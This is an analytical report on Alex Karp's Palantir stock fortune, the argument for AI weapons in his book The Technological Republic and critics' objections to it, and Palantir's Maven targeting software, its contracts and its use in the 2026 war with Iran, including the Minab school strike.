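# Alex Karp's Palantir fortune and his case for military AI

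## How Palantir's share price made Alex Karp a multibillionaire

Alex Karp is a co-founder and the chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data and AI software to armed forces, government agencies and businesses. Palantir's shares rose almost 28-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, and Karp's stake made him a multibillionaire. Over the same period he became a prominent advocate of AI weapons, meaning weapons and targeting systems that use AI to help find, select or strike targets. He has argued in a book, letters to shareholders and interviews that American technologists should build them for the West.

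### Palantir and its customers

Karp founded Palantir in 2003 with several others, including the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Karp, who had studied philosophy, has run the company since 2005. The founders first had a fraud-detection tool in mind, according to *Palantir CEO Alex Karp made nearly $2 billion from selling company stock* (Ivanova, 2025). Thiel paid for the early work, and the CIA's venture-capital arm invested later. Thiel still chairs the board, though he and Karp have differed in politics. Karp has called himself a socialist, supported Kamala Harris in 2024, and complained that Thiel's backing of Donald Trump made Palantir's work harder.

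Large organisations often keep their records in dozens of incompatible systems. An army may keep drone video in one place, intelligence reports in another and supply records in a third. Palantir's software joins these sources so that staff and AI models can search them and act on them in one program. As The Information points out, the software runs on other companies' large language models. Palantir does not train its own, which keeps its costs low. In the first half of 2026 its operations generated $2.1 billion in cash, while its capital spending was only $22 million. In the autumn of 2025 it had 911 customers, by the count of Mohanty and Panda (2025), and the average customer paid about $1.3 million a quarter.

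Palantir's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $2.313 billion, 96% more than a year earlier. The United States supplied 84% of it, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). US commercial revenue reached $984 million, passing US government revenue ($953 million) for the first time, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*. Palantir credited the commercial growth to demand for what it calls sovereign AI, which customers run and adapt under their own control.

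About half of Palantir's federal revenue has come from the military. Ivanova cites federal spending data showing that Palantir had received $2.7 billion from the federal government by February 2025, including $1.4 billion from the Department of Defense. The Defense Department total includes the Maven contracts, for software that supports military targeting. Palantir's civilian government customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Its private customers include the weapons maker Anduril, which paid it $17.66 million in 2025.

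### The 2020 grant

Palantir joined the stock market in September 2020 through a direct listing, in which existing shareholders start trading their shares and the company raises no new money. A few weeks earlier, it had given Karp the award behind most of his later gains. According to Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he received options to buy 141 million shares at $11.38 each, and 39 million restricted stock units, each of which turns into one share when it vests. Both parts vest in 40 equal quarterly instalments from August 2021 to May 2031, provided that Karp keeps working for the company. A pay consultant told Ivanova (2025), in *Surging stock made Palantir's Alex Karp $6.8 billion richer last year*, that three years is more typical than ten for such an award.

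The options had no exercise value when Karp got them, because a share was worth $7.60 and the exercise price was $11.38. An option's exercise value is the market price minus $11.38, or zero if the market price is lower, so it rises and falls by a much larger percentage than the share price, as the year-end figures show. The prices here are calculated from the proxy statement's index of shareholder returns and its closing price for 2025.

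| Year-end | Share price | Gain from exercising one option | "Compensation actually paid" to Karp for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $18.21 | $6.83 | –$0.89 billion |
| 2022 | $6.42 | none | –$1.71 billion |
| 2023 | $17.17 | $5.79 | $1.10 billion |
| 2024 | $75.63 | $64.25 | $6.79 billion |
| 2025 | $177.75 | $166.37 | $11.09 billion |

Palantir's shares rose 340% during 2024, and the gain on each of Karp's options grew elevenfold.

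The last column shows "compensation actually paid", a figure US rules require companies to publish. It starts with the executive's ordinary pay, excluding the value of any awards granted that year. It then adds the year's change in the value of older awards that remain unvested, plus the change, up to the vesting date, in those that vested during the year. Karp received no new stock in any of these years. His ordinary pay for 2024 was under $5 million, mostly for security and travel (the proxy statement lists $4.36 million in one table and $4.63 million in another). The unvested part of his 2020 grant gained $6.51 billion in value that year, and the instalments that vested gained $277 million by their vesting dates. Together with his ordinary pay, these gains total $6.79 billion.

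Palantir notes that the figure "does not reflect the amount of compensation actually paid". It also doesn't measure Karp's total gain, because it leaves out any rise in the value of shares he already owned outright. Egor Matveyev, who teaches finance at MIT, told Ivanova, "Everything he's realizing goes back to that original grant."

### What Karp owns, and what he controls

On 6 April 2026 Karp held 6.4 million Class A shares, which trade on the stock exchange, and 51.4 million Class B shares, which he can convert into Class A one for one. He also had 34.5 million options that he could exercise by early June. Together he had about 92 million shares and options, so a $10 change in the share price changes their value by about $920 million. He had pledged 3 million of the shares as collateral for personal debts.

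Karp had a further 77.6 million options and 21.5 million stock units that had not vested at the end of 2025. At the year-end share price they were worth about $16.7 billion, more than any estimate of his wealth below. He will receive all of them only if he stays at Palantir until 2031.

Karp owned about 2.4% of Palantir's shares in April 2026 but had 11.4% of the votes, because each Class B share carries ten votes. Karp, Thiel and a third founder, Stephen Cohen, also have special Class F stock in a trust. The number of votes it carries rises or falls to bring the three founders' combined share of the vote to 49.999999%, although they owned only about 7% of the company. The trust votes as at least two of the three instruct. The arrangement lasts as long as the founders who are party to it together keep 100 million shares or equivalent securities, a threshold that falls if one of them withdraws.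 They can therefore sell a good deal of stock without reducing their combined voting power. In *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, the NYC Comptroller objected to this "disproportionate voting power" and argued that it makes independent oversight by the board more important, particularly of Palantir's work for federal enforcement agencies.

### Sales and estimates of his wealth

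From the start of 2024 to February 2025, Karp sold 38 million of his shares for $1.88 billion, according to trading data in Ivanova's report. About $1.4 billion of that came from 25 million shares sold in the weeks around the November 2024 presidential election. He sold under a 10b5-1 plan, an arrangement under US securities law in which an executive sets the terms of sales in advance and then takes no part in carrying them out. Such a plan can include price triggers, so heavy selling during a surge in the share price is weak evidence that the seller was reacting to that week's news.

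In hindsight, Karp sold early. He sold the 38 million shares at an average price of just under $50, and they would have been worth $6.8 billion at the end of 2025. His planned sales have since become much smaller. The plan for 2025 allowed him to sell up to 9.975 million shares, while a later plan, which Fortune (2026) found in a company filing, covers at most 360,000 Class A shares through November 2026.

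Published estimates of Karp's wealth have roughly followed Palantir's share price. *Palantir's CTO became an overnight billionaire thanks to soaring stock* (Fore, 2025) reported that Bloomberg's index of billionaires put him at more than $15 billion in August 2025, up $8 billion since January, which implies roughly $7 billion at the start of the year. *With a $15 billion net worth* (Fore, 2026) again put the figure at about $15 billion in July 2026, although Palantir's market value had fallen from $411 billion to about $322 billion in the meantime. New instalments of his 2020 grant had vested every quarter, which probably made up for part of the fall.

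The July estimate of $15 billion can be roughly checked against the proxy statement. A company value of $322 billion is about $134 a share. At that price, the shares Karp held in April would be worth $7.8 billion and his exercisable options $4.2 billion, for a total of $12 billion. His pre-tax proceeds from share sales cover much of the remaining $3 billion. The estimate is too low to include his unvested awards, which would have added about $11 billion.

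Some estimates of Karp's fortune come out below $1 billion because they count only his Class A shares. Company insiders must report their trades to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, and each entry gives the number of shares of that one class left after the trade. The entry for a sale by Karp on 20 February 2026, as reproduced by PortfolioSavvy (2026), lists 6.8 million remaining Class A shares and a price of $132.03, which gives a value of $0.9 billion. His Class B shares and options, based on the April count, were worth about $11 billion more at the same price.

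### How far the fortune rests on expectations

A share price reflects both a company's current earnings and what investors think it will earn in future. Dividing Palantir's market value by its annualised revenue (the latest quarter's revenue times four) gives a rough sense of how much of that value depends on future earnings.

When Palantir announced its results in November 2025, StockStory put its market value at $491.5 billion. Quarterly revenue was $1.18 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025), or $4.72 billion annualised, so investors were paying about 104 times annualised revenue. The shares fell by nearly 19% within a month, which cut the company's market value to around $400 billion and the multiple to about 84. In November 2026, the market value was $430 billion and annualised revenue was $9.25 billion, a multiple of about 46.

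Revenue nearly doubled over the year, but the company's value fell by an eighth. Investors in November 2025 had already paid for the growth that followed, and for a good deal more. At the later multiple of 46 times revenue, Palantir would have been worth about $220 billion at that time, less than half its actual value. The market's response to good news fits this. Fortune (2025) reported that the shares slipped about 3.5% in after-hours trading in November 2025, even though revenue had beaten forecasts and Karp called the results "arguably the best" any software company had ever delivered. In November 2026 revenue grew even faster, but after a brief rise the shares dropped again, by 3.6%.

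The 2024 surge owed even more to changed expectations. Quarterly revenue rose by a little over a third, from $533 million in the second quarter of 2023 to about $725 million in the third quarter of 2024, while the share price more than quadrupled in 2024 alone.

In Karp's favor, the multiple has come down mostly because revenue grew, not because the share price collapsed, so his fortune is backed by a larger business than it was a year earlier. Palantir is also solidly profitable, with net income of $1.6 billion in 2025 after losses in 2021 and 2022. Still, the company is valued at 46 times revenue, and even 20 times would be high for a software company. If the multiple fell to 20 and revenue stayed the same, Palantir would be worth $185 billion, or about $77 a share. Karp's April holdings would then be worth about $6.7 billion, compared with about $16 billion at the November 2026 valuation.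 By this estimate, well over half of his fortune depends on growth that has not happened yet.

Karp expects the growth to come, and says its effect on the distribution of wealth worries him. In July 2026 he told Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, that AI would raise the average person's standard of living while the people involved in building it became 10 or 100 times richer. "That's a problem for society," he said. He guessed that AI might make him 20 times wealthier, and that middle-class salaries might double over a decade. Fore quotes him describing a "complete decoupling of unimaginable wealth and normal wealth". In the same conversation he complained that people in the industry oversell AI.

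A twentyfold gain would take Karp to about $300 billion. Even if every option and stock unit from the 2020 grant vested and he sold nothing more, his stake would reach that sum only if Palantir were worth around $4 trillion, close to the value of the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2025. The gap he describes is already wide inside his own company. Palantir's median employee earned $235,115 in 2025. The official ratio of the chief executive's pay to that figure is 37 to 1, but it counts only Karp's ordinary pay of $8.6 million. If his $11.09 billion of "compensation actually paid" is used instead, the ratio is about 47,000 to 1.

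## The argument of The Technological Republic for AI weapons, and the objections

While Palantir's shares were rising, Karp was telling American engineers that they had a duty to do the kind of work his company sells. He made the case in *The Technological Republic*, a bestseller published in February 2025 and written with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, who also helps him write his letters to shareholders. The book argues that the software industry should "rebuild its relationship with government" and turn its talent to national defence. Much of the book concerns other subjects, such as the decline of a shared American culture and the way Palantir organises its staff.

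### The argument in six steps

Karp and Zamiska do not number their steps, but their case for AI weapons runs as follows.

1. Silicon Valley grew out of military research. From the late 1950s Fairchild Camera and Instrument, whose semiconductor division was in Mountain View, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA spy satellites. For a time after the Second World War, Santa Clara County produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Lockheed and other arms makers employed thousands of people in the area into the 1990s.
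2. Its engineers owe a debt to the state that protects them. The technology sector has an "affirmative obligation to support the state that made its rise possible". Engineers live under American military protection and bear none of its costs. Democratic governments also need their help, because voters lose faith in a government that can't deliver security and growth.
3. They turned to consumer products instead. Founders raised enormous sums for photo-sharing and food-delivery apps. Karp and Zamiska blame an elite that has drifted away from the rest of the country and a generation of programmers that has never known war. They also blame the attacks on American identity in the 1960s and 1970s, which they consider partly justified but which put nothing in its place.
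4. AI will succeed nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening a response too costly to risk. Drone swarms and robots "will dominate the coming battlefield". Karp gave a further reason in a 2024 interview, which Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) quotes: nuclear threats deter less well now, because the West is very unlikely to carry them out and its adversaries might.
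5. Adversaries will build AI weapons regardless of what American engineers decide.
6. So democracies must build better ones. The Defense Department has to become an organisation that can "design, build, and acquire AI weaponry", in partnership with the software industry. The law professor Aaron Voloj Dessauer describes the goal as a new Manhattan Project that would give America and its allies exclusive control of the most advanced AI weapons. Dessauer (2025), in *America's Discontent with Democracy*, reviewed the book favourably.

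Steps 1 to 3 are about duty and steps 4 to 6 are about strategy, and a reader could accept either half without the other. A debt to the country doesn't determine what engineers should build, so the case for weapons in particular has to come from the strategic half. In reply to Palantir's later version of the debt claim, Backer (2026) said that everyone owes a moral debt to the republic. Most people don't repay it by building weapons. Karp and Zamiska complain that Silicon Valley neglected medicine and education as well as defence, so an engineer could presumably repay the country by working on vaccines.

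### Google and Project Maven

The book's main example of the third step is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. The Pentagon began the programme in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence, at first by labelling drone imagery. In the spring of 2018 thousands of Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, signed an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Google declined to renew its contract, and Palantir took on the work. According to Quillette's *Deprograming Patriotism* (2025), a favourable review, Thiel attacked Google in the New York Times the following year, pointing out that it had dropped the Pentagon soon after opening an AI lab in Beijing, although Chinese policy requires researchers to share their work with the army. Quillette presents the book as an extension of Thiel's critique.

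Google's later conduct weakens the example. As Liberties notes, the company pursued similar Pentagon contracts once the protests had died down, and Pichai told Congress in 2020 that it was "deeply committed to supporting the military and U.S. government". The large technology companies together hold tens of billions of dollars in military contracts. Dessauer says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have announced work with the US military. The value of venture-capital deals in defence grew 18-fold over a decade, according to Financial Times figures in The American Conservative's *Battle Hymn of the Technological Republic* (2025).

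By 2025, Karp and Zamiska's claim that Silicon Valley companies had rejected military work was no longer true. Their claim is better supported when applied to the companies' staff. Dessauer, who welcomes the change in the companies, thinks many of their engineers may still be reluctant to do military work.

### From the 2023 essay to the 2026 theses

Karp had already published most of the argument in the New York Times on 25 July 2023. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) compared the creators of advanced AI to the physicists who built the atomic bomb, and rejected calls to halt its development. But he called fears about AI "not unjustified" and accepted that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software brings risks. He wanted engineers and regulators to limit AI programs' ability to connect themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. Karp and Zamiska also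 tried out many of the book's ideas in letters to Palantir's shareholders. Fortune (2025) counted 14 quarterly letters in three years, with attacks on "technocratic elites" and on "critics and bystanders" who distrust technology.

On the weekend of 18–19 April 2026, Palantir posted a summary of the book on X in 22 short theses. The post had 32 million views within days, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Several theses repeat the 2023 essay almost word for word, including the prediction that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. The tone is harder than in the essay, where Karp presented a choice between reining in AI and allowing freer experimentation. The fifth thesis treats AI weapons as inevitable and leaves open only "who will build them and for what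 purpose".

Other theses call for universal national service, better pay for public servants and an end to the post-war restraint of Germany and Japan. The most scrutinized one describes some cultures as "regressive and harmful". The economist Yanis Varoufakis commented, "If Evil could tweet, this is what it would!" Cas Mudde, who studies populism, called the text "Technofascism pure" and urged Europe to stop doing business with Palantir, as DW's *Palantir* (2026) reported. A columnist in Utah's Deseret News (2026) joked that if a "tech lord" talks for long enough, "the sociopathy will come shining through". Drezner, who studies international relations, was calmer. In *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, he found some of the points harmless and mostly agreed that American power had produced a long peace.

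The case for AI weapons does not depend on ranking cultures, so most of this anger does not refute the six steps. The reaction abroad is more damaging, because Karp also wants to arm America's allies with such software. In *Palantir's 'Manifesto' and the Digital Sovereignty of Other Nations*, Görgen (2026) asks readers to imagine a Brazilian AI company with early funding from Brazil's intelligence agency and contracts in American public health and education. If it published the same theses about Brazil, he argues, Washington would summon the ambassador and open investigations. Allies who accept this argument have grounds to buy their military software elsewhere.

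### Karp's interest in the conclusion

Karp grows richer when armed forces buy more software, a point critics have raised since his first essay. Meyer (2023), in *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, told readers to "beware the power of self-interest" in calls for closer ties between the military and technology companies. Karpf (2026), in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, reads the book and the theses as a request for the government to spend more on Palantir products. Forever Wars' *The Tech Oligarch's Republic* interprets the "moral debt" as an instruction to make weapons for the Pentagon.

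Karp acknowledged in the 2023 essay that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", and wrote that its interests and the country's were "fundamentally aligned". His example was that Palantir had never worked in Russia, so it had no business to give up there after the invasion of Ukraine. In the book's preface, Karp and Zamiska add that people who build such powerful technology have a responsibility to defend their views in public.

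This objection applies only to Karp, since his interest as a weapons supplier doesn't affect whether the six steps are sound. His interest does matter where readers have to take his word. Meyer allowed that China's progress in military AI might justify a closer alliance between the US military and industry, but noted that, if so, "the knockout evidence isn't public". Karp has also claimed that Palantir prevented several terror attacks in Europe on the scale of Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, a claim outsiders can hardly check. His interest also bears on who should build the weapons, which the argument leaves open. The US government ran the original Manhattan Project, and someone could accept all six steps and still want public laboratories to do the work.

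### Which West, and whose government

In the preface, Karp and Zamiska connect "the West" with the protection of individual rights against encroachment by the state. They also ask for a "national project" and a shared identity, but say little about the content of either. Critics in the centre and on the right find this too vague to justify an arms programme. Barthold (2025) complains in *A Self-Important, Garbled Vision for the Future*, published in the centrist Bulwark, that the book offers no roadmap. The American Conservative's reviewer agrees that China is a grave threat, but finds less than a page on the nature of that threat and no reckoning with the mistakes that led America into Iraq and kept it in Afghanistan.

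The definition in the preface is a bigger problem for Karp, because the government that buys the weapons may not meet it. On 18 February 2025, while promoting the book, he said on television that the West was "obviously superior". Ten days later, Donald Trump and JD Vance berated the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in the Oval Office. Barthold's most charitable reading was that Karp and Zamiska had written the book for one president and published it under another. He argued that they had taken liberalism for granted while warning Americans not to take security for granted.

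Thirteen former Palantir employees, including software engineers, managers and a former member of the privacy and civil liberties team, made a related complaint in an open letter in May 2025. Weeks earlier, Immigration and Customs Enforcement had agreed to pay Palantir $30 million for "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements, according to KPBS's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025). The signatories wrote that Palantir was abandoning the principles that had drawn them to it, among them protecting the vulnerable and developing AI responsibly. They accused big technology companies of "normalizing authoritarianism" and criticised Palantir's "increasingly violent rhetoric". Palantir did not respond to requests for comment.

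Thirteen signatories are few compared with a staff of about 4,000. But the silence of the others is weak evidence that they approve, because Palantir asks most departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and many still own its shares. The letter deals mainly with surveillance and deportation, and hardly at all with weapons. It is still awkward for Karp, because the signatories had done what he asks of engineers by working for a government contractor, and had come to distrust what the government was doing.

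On surveillance, The Nation (2026) quotes Karp as saying that Palantir's software "requires people to conform with Fourth Amendment data protections", meaning the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The left-wing magazine objects that he hasn't asked the immigration agency to stop using the software against peaceful protesters. Dessauer, who defends Karp on weapons, repeats two questions from the book. The first is whether the world wouldn't be better off if America won a war it had to fight, and the second is whether you would rather live in an order dominated by the United States or by China.

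Most Western readers will give the answers Karp wants. Those answers support having weapons at least as good as China's, but they don't settle what an American government may do with them. *Liberties* goes further and asks what would be left of the West if it could survive only by abandoning its ideals. Karp had recently praised US operations in Venezuela and Iran as "one society just totally dominating", and mocked friends who would prefer a system based on law. The objection applies to step 6 of the argument, which is about arming democracies, because a supplier can only arm governments, and a weapon bought under one president stays in service under the next.

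### When force is just

Philosophers of just war ask when a state may go to war and what it may do once fighting begins. Karp and Zamiska discuss necessary violence in a short chapter that moves from the Talmud to the game theorist Thomas Schelling and Einstein's dealings with Roosevelt. Robbins, in *The Technological Republic (Review)*, agrees with most of the book but says that seven pages are too few for such large questions. Elsewhere, Karp and Zamiska say that a country must understand its leverage before it debates whether a policy is just.

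Karp replied in the New York Times, "I want less war," and said the way to stop war was to have the best technology and frighten the enemy. If a weapon deters so well that nobody ever fires it, the question of whom it may justly kill hardly arises. That has been roughly true of nuclear weapons since 1945. But US forces have already used targeting software for airstrikes in the war against Iran, as DW notes, and deterrence can't justify each of those strikes.

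The book's proposal for national service is a better answer. Karp and Zamiska want the United States to consider ending its all-volunteer force and to fight the next war only if everyone shares the risk. Leaders whose own children might be sent to the front should be slower to start an unjust war. Drezner is partly persuaded, though he thinks a draft would weaken the military. The American Conservative points to the First World War, when British officers, drawn largely from the upper classes, were nearly one and a half times as likely to die as ordinary soldiers. Britain still fought what the reviewer considers an avoidable catastrophe. Karp's own weapons would also weaken the check, because citizens share less risk when drones and robots do more of the fighting.

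### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The fourth step is the weakest. Drezner denies that the atomic age is ending, because an AI arms race would not end the nuclear one. A nuclear-armed country that fell behind in drone swarms would still have warheads that an attacker would have to fear.

AI also lacks several features that helped nuclear deterrence work. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large, expensive plants can produce. States can detect one another's nuclear tests and count missile silos from satellites, so each has a fair idea of what the other could do. Trained AI software, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and a thief can copy a secret one. States also can't tell from satellite photographs how good a rival's targeting software is.

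These differences matter because, as Schelling writes in a line that Karp quotes, "To be coercive, violence has to be anticipated." A rival can't anticipate a capability it doesn't know about, and a government that shows off its software to frighten a rival also helps the rival to counter it. Dessauer describes the aim as exclusive control of the best AI weapons, but that control would be hard to keep for the same reasons that the weapons are hard to count.

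Karp conceded in the essay that AI's capabilities are "far less visible" than the bomb's, but insisted that they matter as much. His best defence is that a threat to send drones is more credible than a threat to destroy a city. The drones themselves, unlike their software, can be seen and counted. But leaders will also be more willing to use such weapons, so the long peace between the nuclear powers is poor evidence that AI weapons would keep the peace.

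Without the nuclear comparison, Karp and Zamiska can still make the more modest argument that an army without AI may lose to one that has it. Cheap copying even strengthens this argument, because it makes adversaries more likely to have the weapons. Drezner likens justifying AI development by pointing to adversaries to a teenager's excuse. He thinks greater military power is the better reason to develop AI, though he notes that the technology still has plenty of faults.

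### Refusal on grounds of conscience

In 2019 Microsoft employees protesting against an army contract wrote that they "did not sign up to develop weapons". Karp complained that engineers like these will write software to place advertisements but not for the Marines. His defenders see a wider cultural failure. A second favourable review in Quillette (2025) traces it to Europe's trauma after the Second World War, which America inherited and turned into "a philosophy of defeat". The American Conservative objects that the book leaves no room for principled refusal and treats refusal as a way of evading hard choices. Dessauer also thinks Karp and Zamiska do not settle the matter. He points out that Henry David Thoreau opposed the Mexican-American War and that people have often defended dissent as a form of patriotism.

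In practice, Karp concedes that individuals may refuse military work. According to Meyer, he said in 2023 that employees who disliked Palantir's military contracts should leave. Some did quit over its support for Israel, according to Current Affairs' *The Fables of Weapons Dealers*. He objects that Google employees who stayed made the company refuse on everyone's behalf.

The venture-capital firm a16z has published a parable about a company that goes further and tries to control how its weapons are used. In it, Oppenheimer runs a private business called McBombalds, which has two atomic bombs in stock. When the US government tries to buy them, he replies that he and his board are not comfortable with using them against Japanese cities. The story makes it look absurd for a supplier to overrule a government in wartime. It is a much weaker argument against an engineer who never agreed to build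 the bomb and who could repay the debt to the country with other work.

Even individual refusals can add up. Dessauer says, for example, that mass resignations by Israeli reservists weakened the country's defences before the attack of 7 October 2023. The reservists were protesting against judicial reforms that many Israelis believed would lead to authoritarian rule, so they too could say that they were defending their country.

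## Palantir's military contracts, lobbying and the record of Maven

Palantir's best-known military product, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven. Google gave up its work on that project in 2018. The system helped US forces strike thousands of targets in Iran in 2026. Karp wants engineers to build this kind of software, and its use in a major war tests his case.

### From sensor data to a strike

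For years the US military collected more footage than its analysts could watch, and kept it in systems that did not work together. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that staff spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. The Maven Smart System combines this work in one program. The sequence below follows *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

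1. Maven gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and displays it on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources by 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search the video and satellite feeds for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each.
3. An analyst checks the label. A few clicks turn it into a proposed target and pass it on for a decision.
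4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out the strike. Staff can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

Other organisations built parts of Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military, has produced computer-vision models for it. Anthropic's Claude has served as the language model that answers analysts' questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has put Claude's future there in doubt. An error in a target could therefore come from old data, a detection model, Palantir's software or the person who approved the strike.

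The best public evidence on speed comes from exercises the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Its targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. CSIS goes further and argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then, but at those rates a great deal depends on the analysts who are supposed to catch the false labels.

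Maven has gained users very quickly. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the first large contract, in May 2024, was meant for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later Maven had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the number rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Many of them play no part in choosing targets. The Marine Corps, which opened Maven to all its units in October 2026, also uses it to file routine situation reports.

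### Contracts, ceilings and the budget

The Pentagon has bought Maven mainly through contracts that cap total spending and let it order licences as needed. The table lists the main Maven agreements and two recent awards for other Palantir software.

| Date | Agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year Maven contract, at first for five combatant commands | Ceiling of $480 million |
| September 2024 | Separate Army contract to extend Maven beyond those commands | $99.8 million |
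| May 2025 | Increase in the May 2024 contract | $795 million more, for a ceiling of $1.275 billion |
| 2025 | Ten-year Army agreement that merged existing contracts | Ceiling of $10 billion |
| September 2026 | Production orders for TITAN, an Army ground station for targeting data, shared with Anduril | $192 million |
| September 2026 | Army software for managing ammunition | $48.1 million |

Two of the Maven figures come from Maher (2025), *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*. The headline describes a contract ceiling as spending, a common mistake, and some outlets also wrongly reported the new total as $13 billion. When the ceiling rose, an Army official said, "No acquisition decisions have been made." The Army wanted to be able to buy licences faster if demand grew, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s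 Maven contract*. For comparison, Palantir had received $1.4 billion from the Defense Department by February 2025 for all its work there, including projects unrelated to Maven.

*Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* describes the $10 billion agreement as a way to consolidate the Army's data and software. The agreement also limits future orders to that amount. The two awards from September 2026 are smaller but firmer commitments. Smith (2026) reported in *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* that Palantir leads production of the ground station while Anduril handles the hardware. Terrill (2026) reported the ammunition award in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*.

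On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. That would give it its own line in the regular defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plans. Maven's image-analysis work had held that status since 2023, under the geospatial agency. Feinberg also told officials to move all the system's contracts under the Army agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The $1.275 billion and $10 billion ceilings therefore overlap, so adding them would count some work twice.

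It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described it as a change Feinberg had directed officials to make. Feinberg had also allowed the research office to delay any step that would interrupt service to troops.

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027, which Congress may cut, includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles. If half of that went to Maven, its budget for one year would nearly equal the ceiling of the whole five-year contract.

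Such a commitment would also make Palantir harder to replace. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) calls Maven government-owned, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". The Marine Corps gets access through a licence, which fits Stanley's description better. If Palantir owns the underlying platform, the Pentagon can't simply hand it to a cheaper supplier. A former senior defence official said that making Maven the military's main command platform would "lock them in for a decade", according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

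### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, US forces using Maven struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. Terrill cites defence officials' figure of more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Stanley put the total at 13,000 in 38 days.

These figures imply about 1,000 targets on the first day and roughly 325 a day for the next five weeks. Planners had probably chosen most of the first day's targets before the war, so the first-day figure is weak evidence of how quickly Maven can find new ones.

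The totals also don't measure how much Maven contributed to each strike. A target struck "with Maven's help" might be one its models found, or one staff already knew about and looked up on its map. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The claims come largely from the department that bought the system, and nobody outside it can check them against individual strikes.

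The strikes did not bring a quick victory. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

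Iran kept fighting after 13,000 strikes, so faster targeting was not enough to frighten it into stopping. This counts against Karp's claim that the best technology stops war by frightening the enemy. One war can't refute the claim, especially as Karp and Zamiska are mainly concerned with deterring rivals that might build AI weapons of their own.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Other counts range up to at least 175.

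The Trump administration first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. Within two weeks, the New York Times reported that US military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the attack violated the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a school, because the military had not taken all feasible precautions. In May, according to Shalev, Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

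Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that military leaders then held off for months on ordering the third stage, a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings in July. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November.

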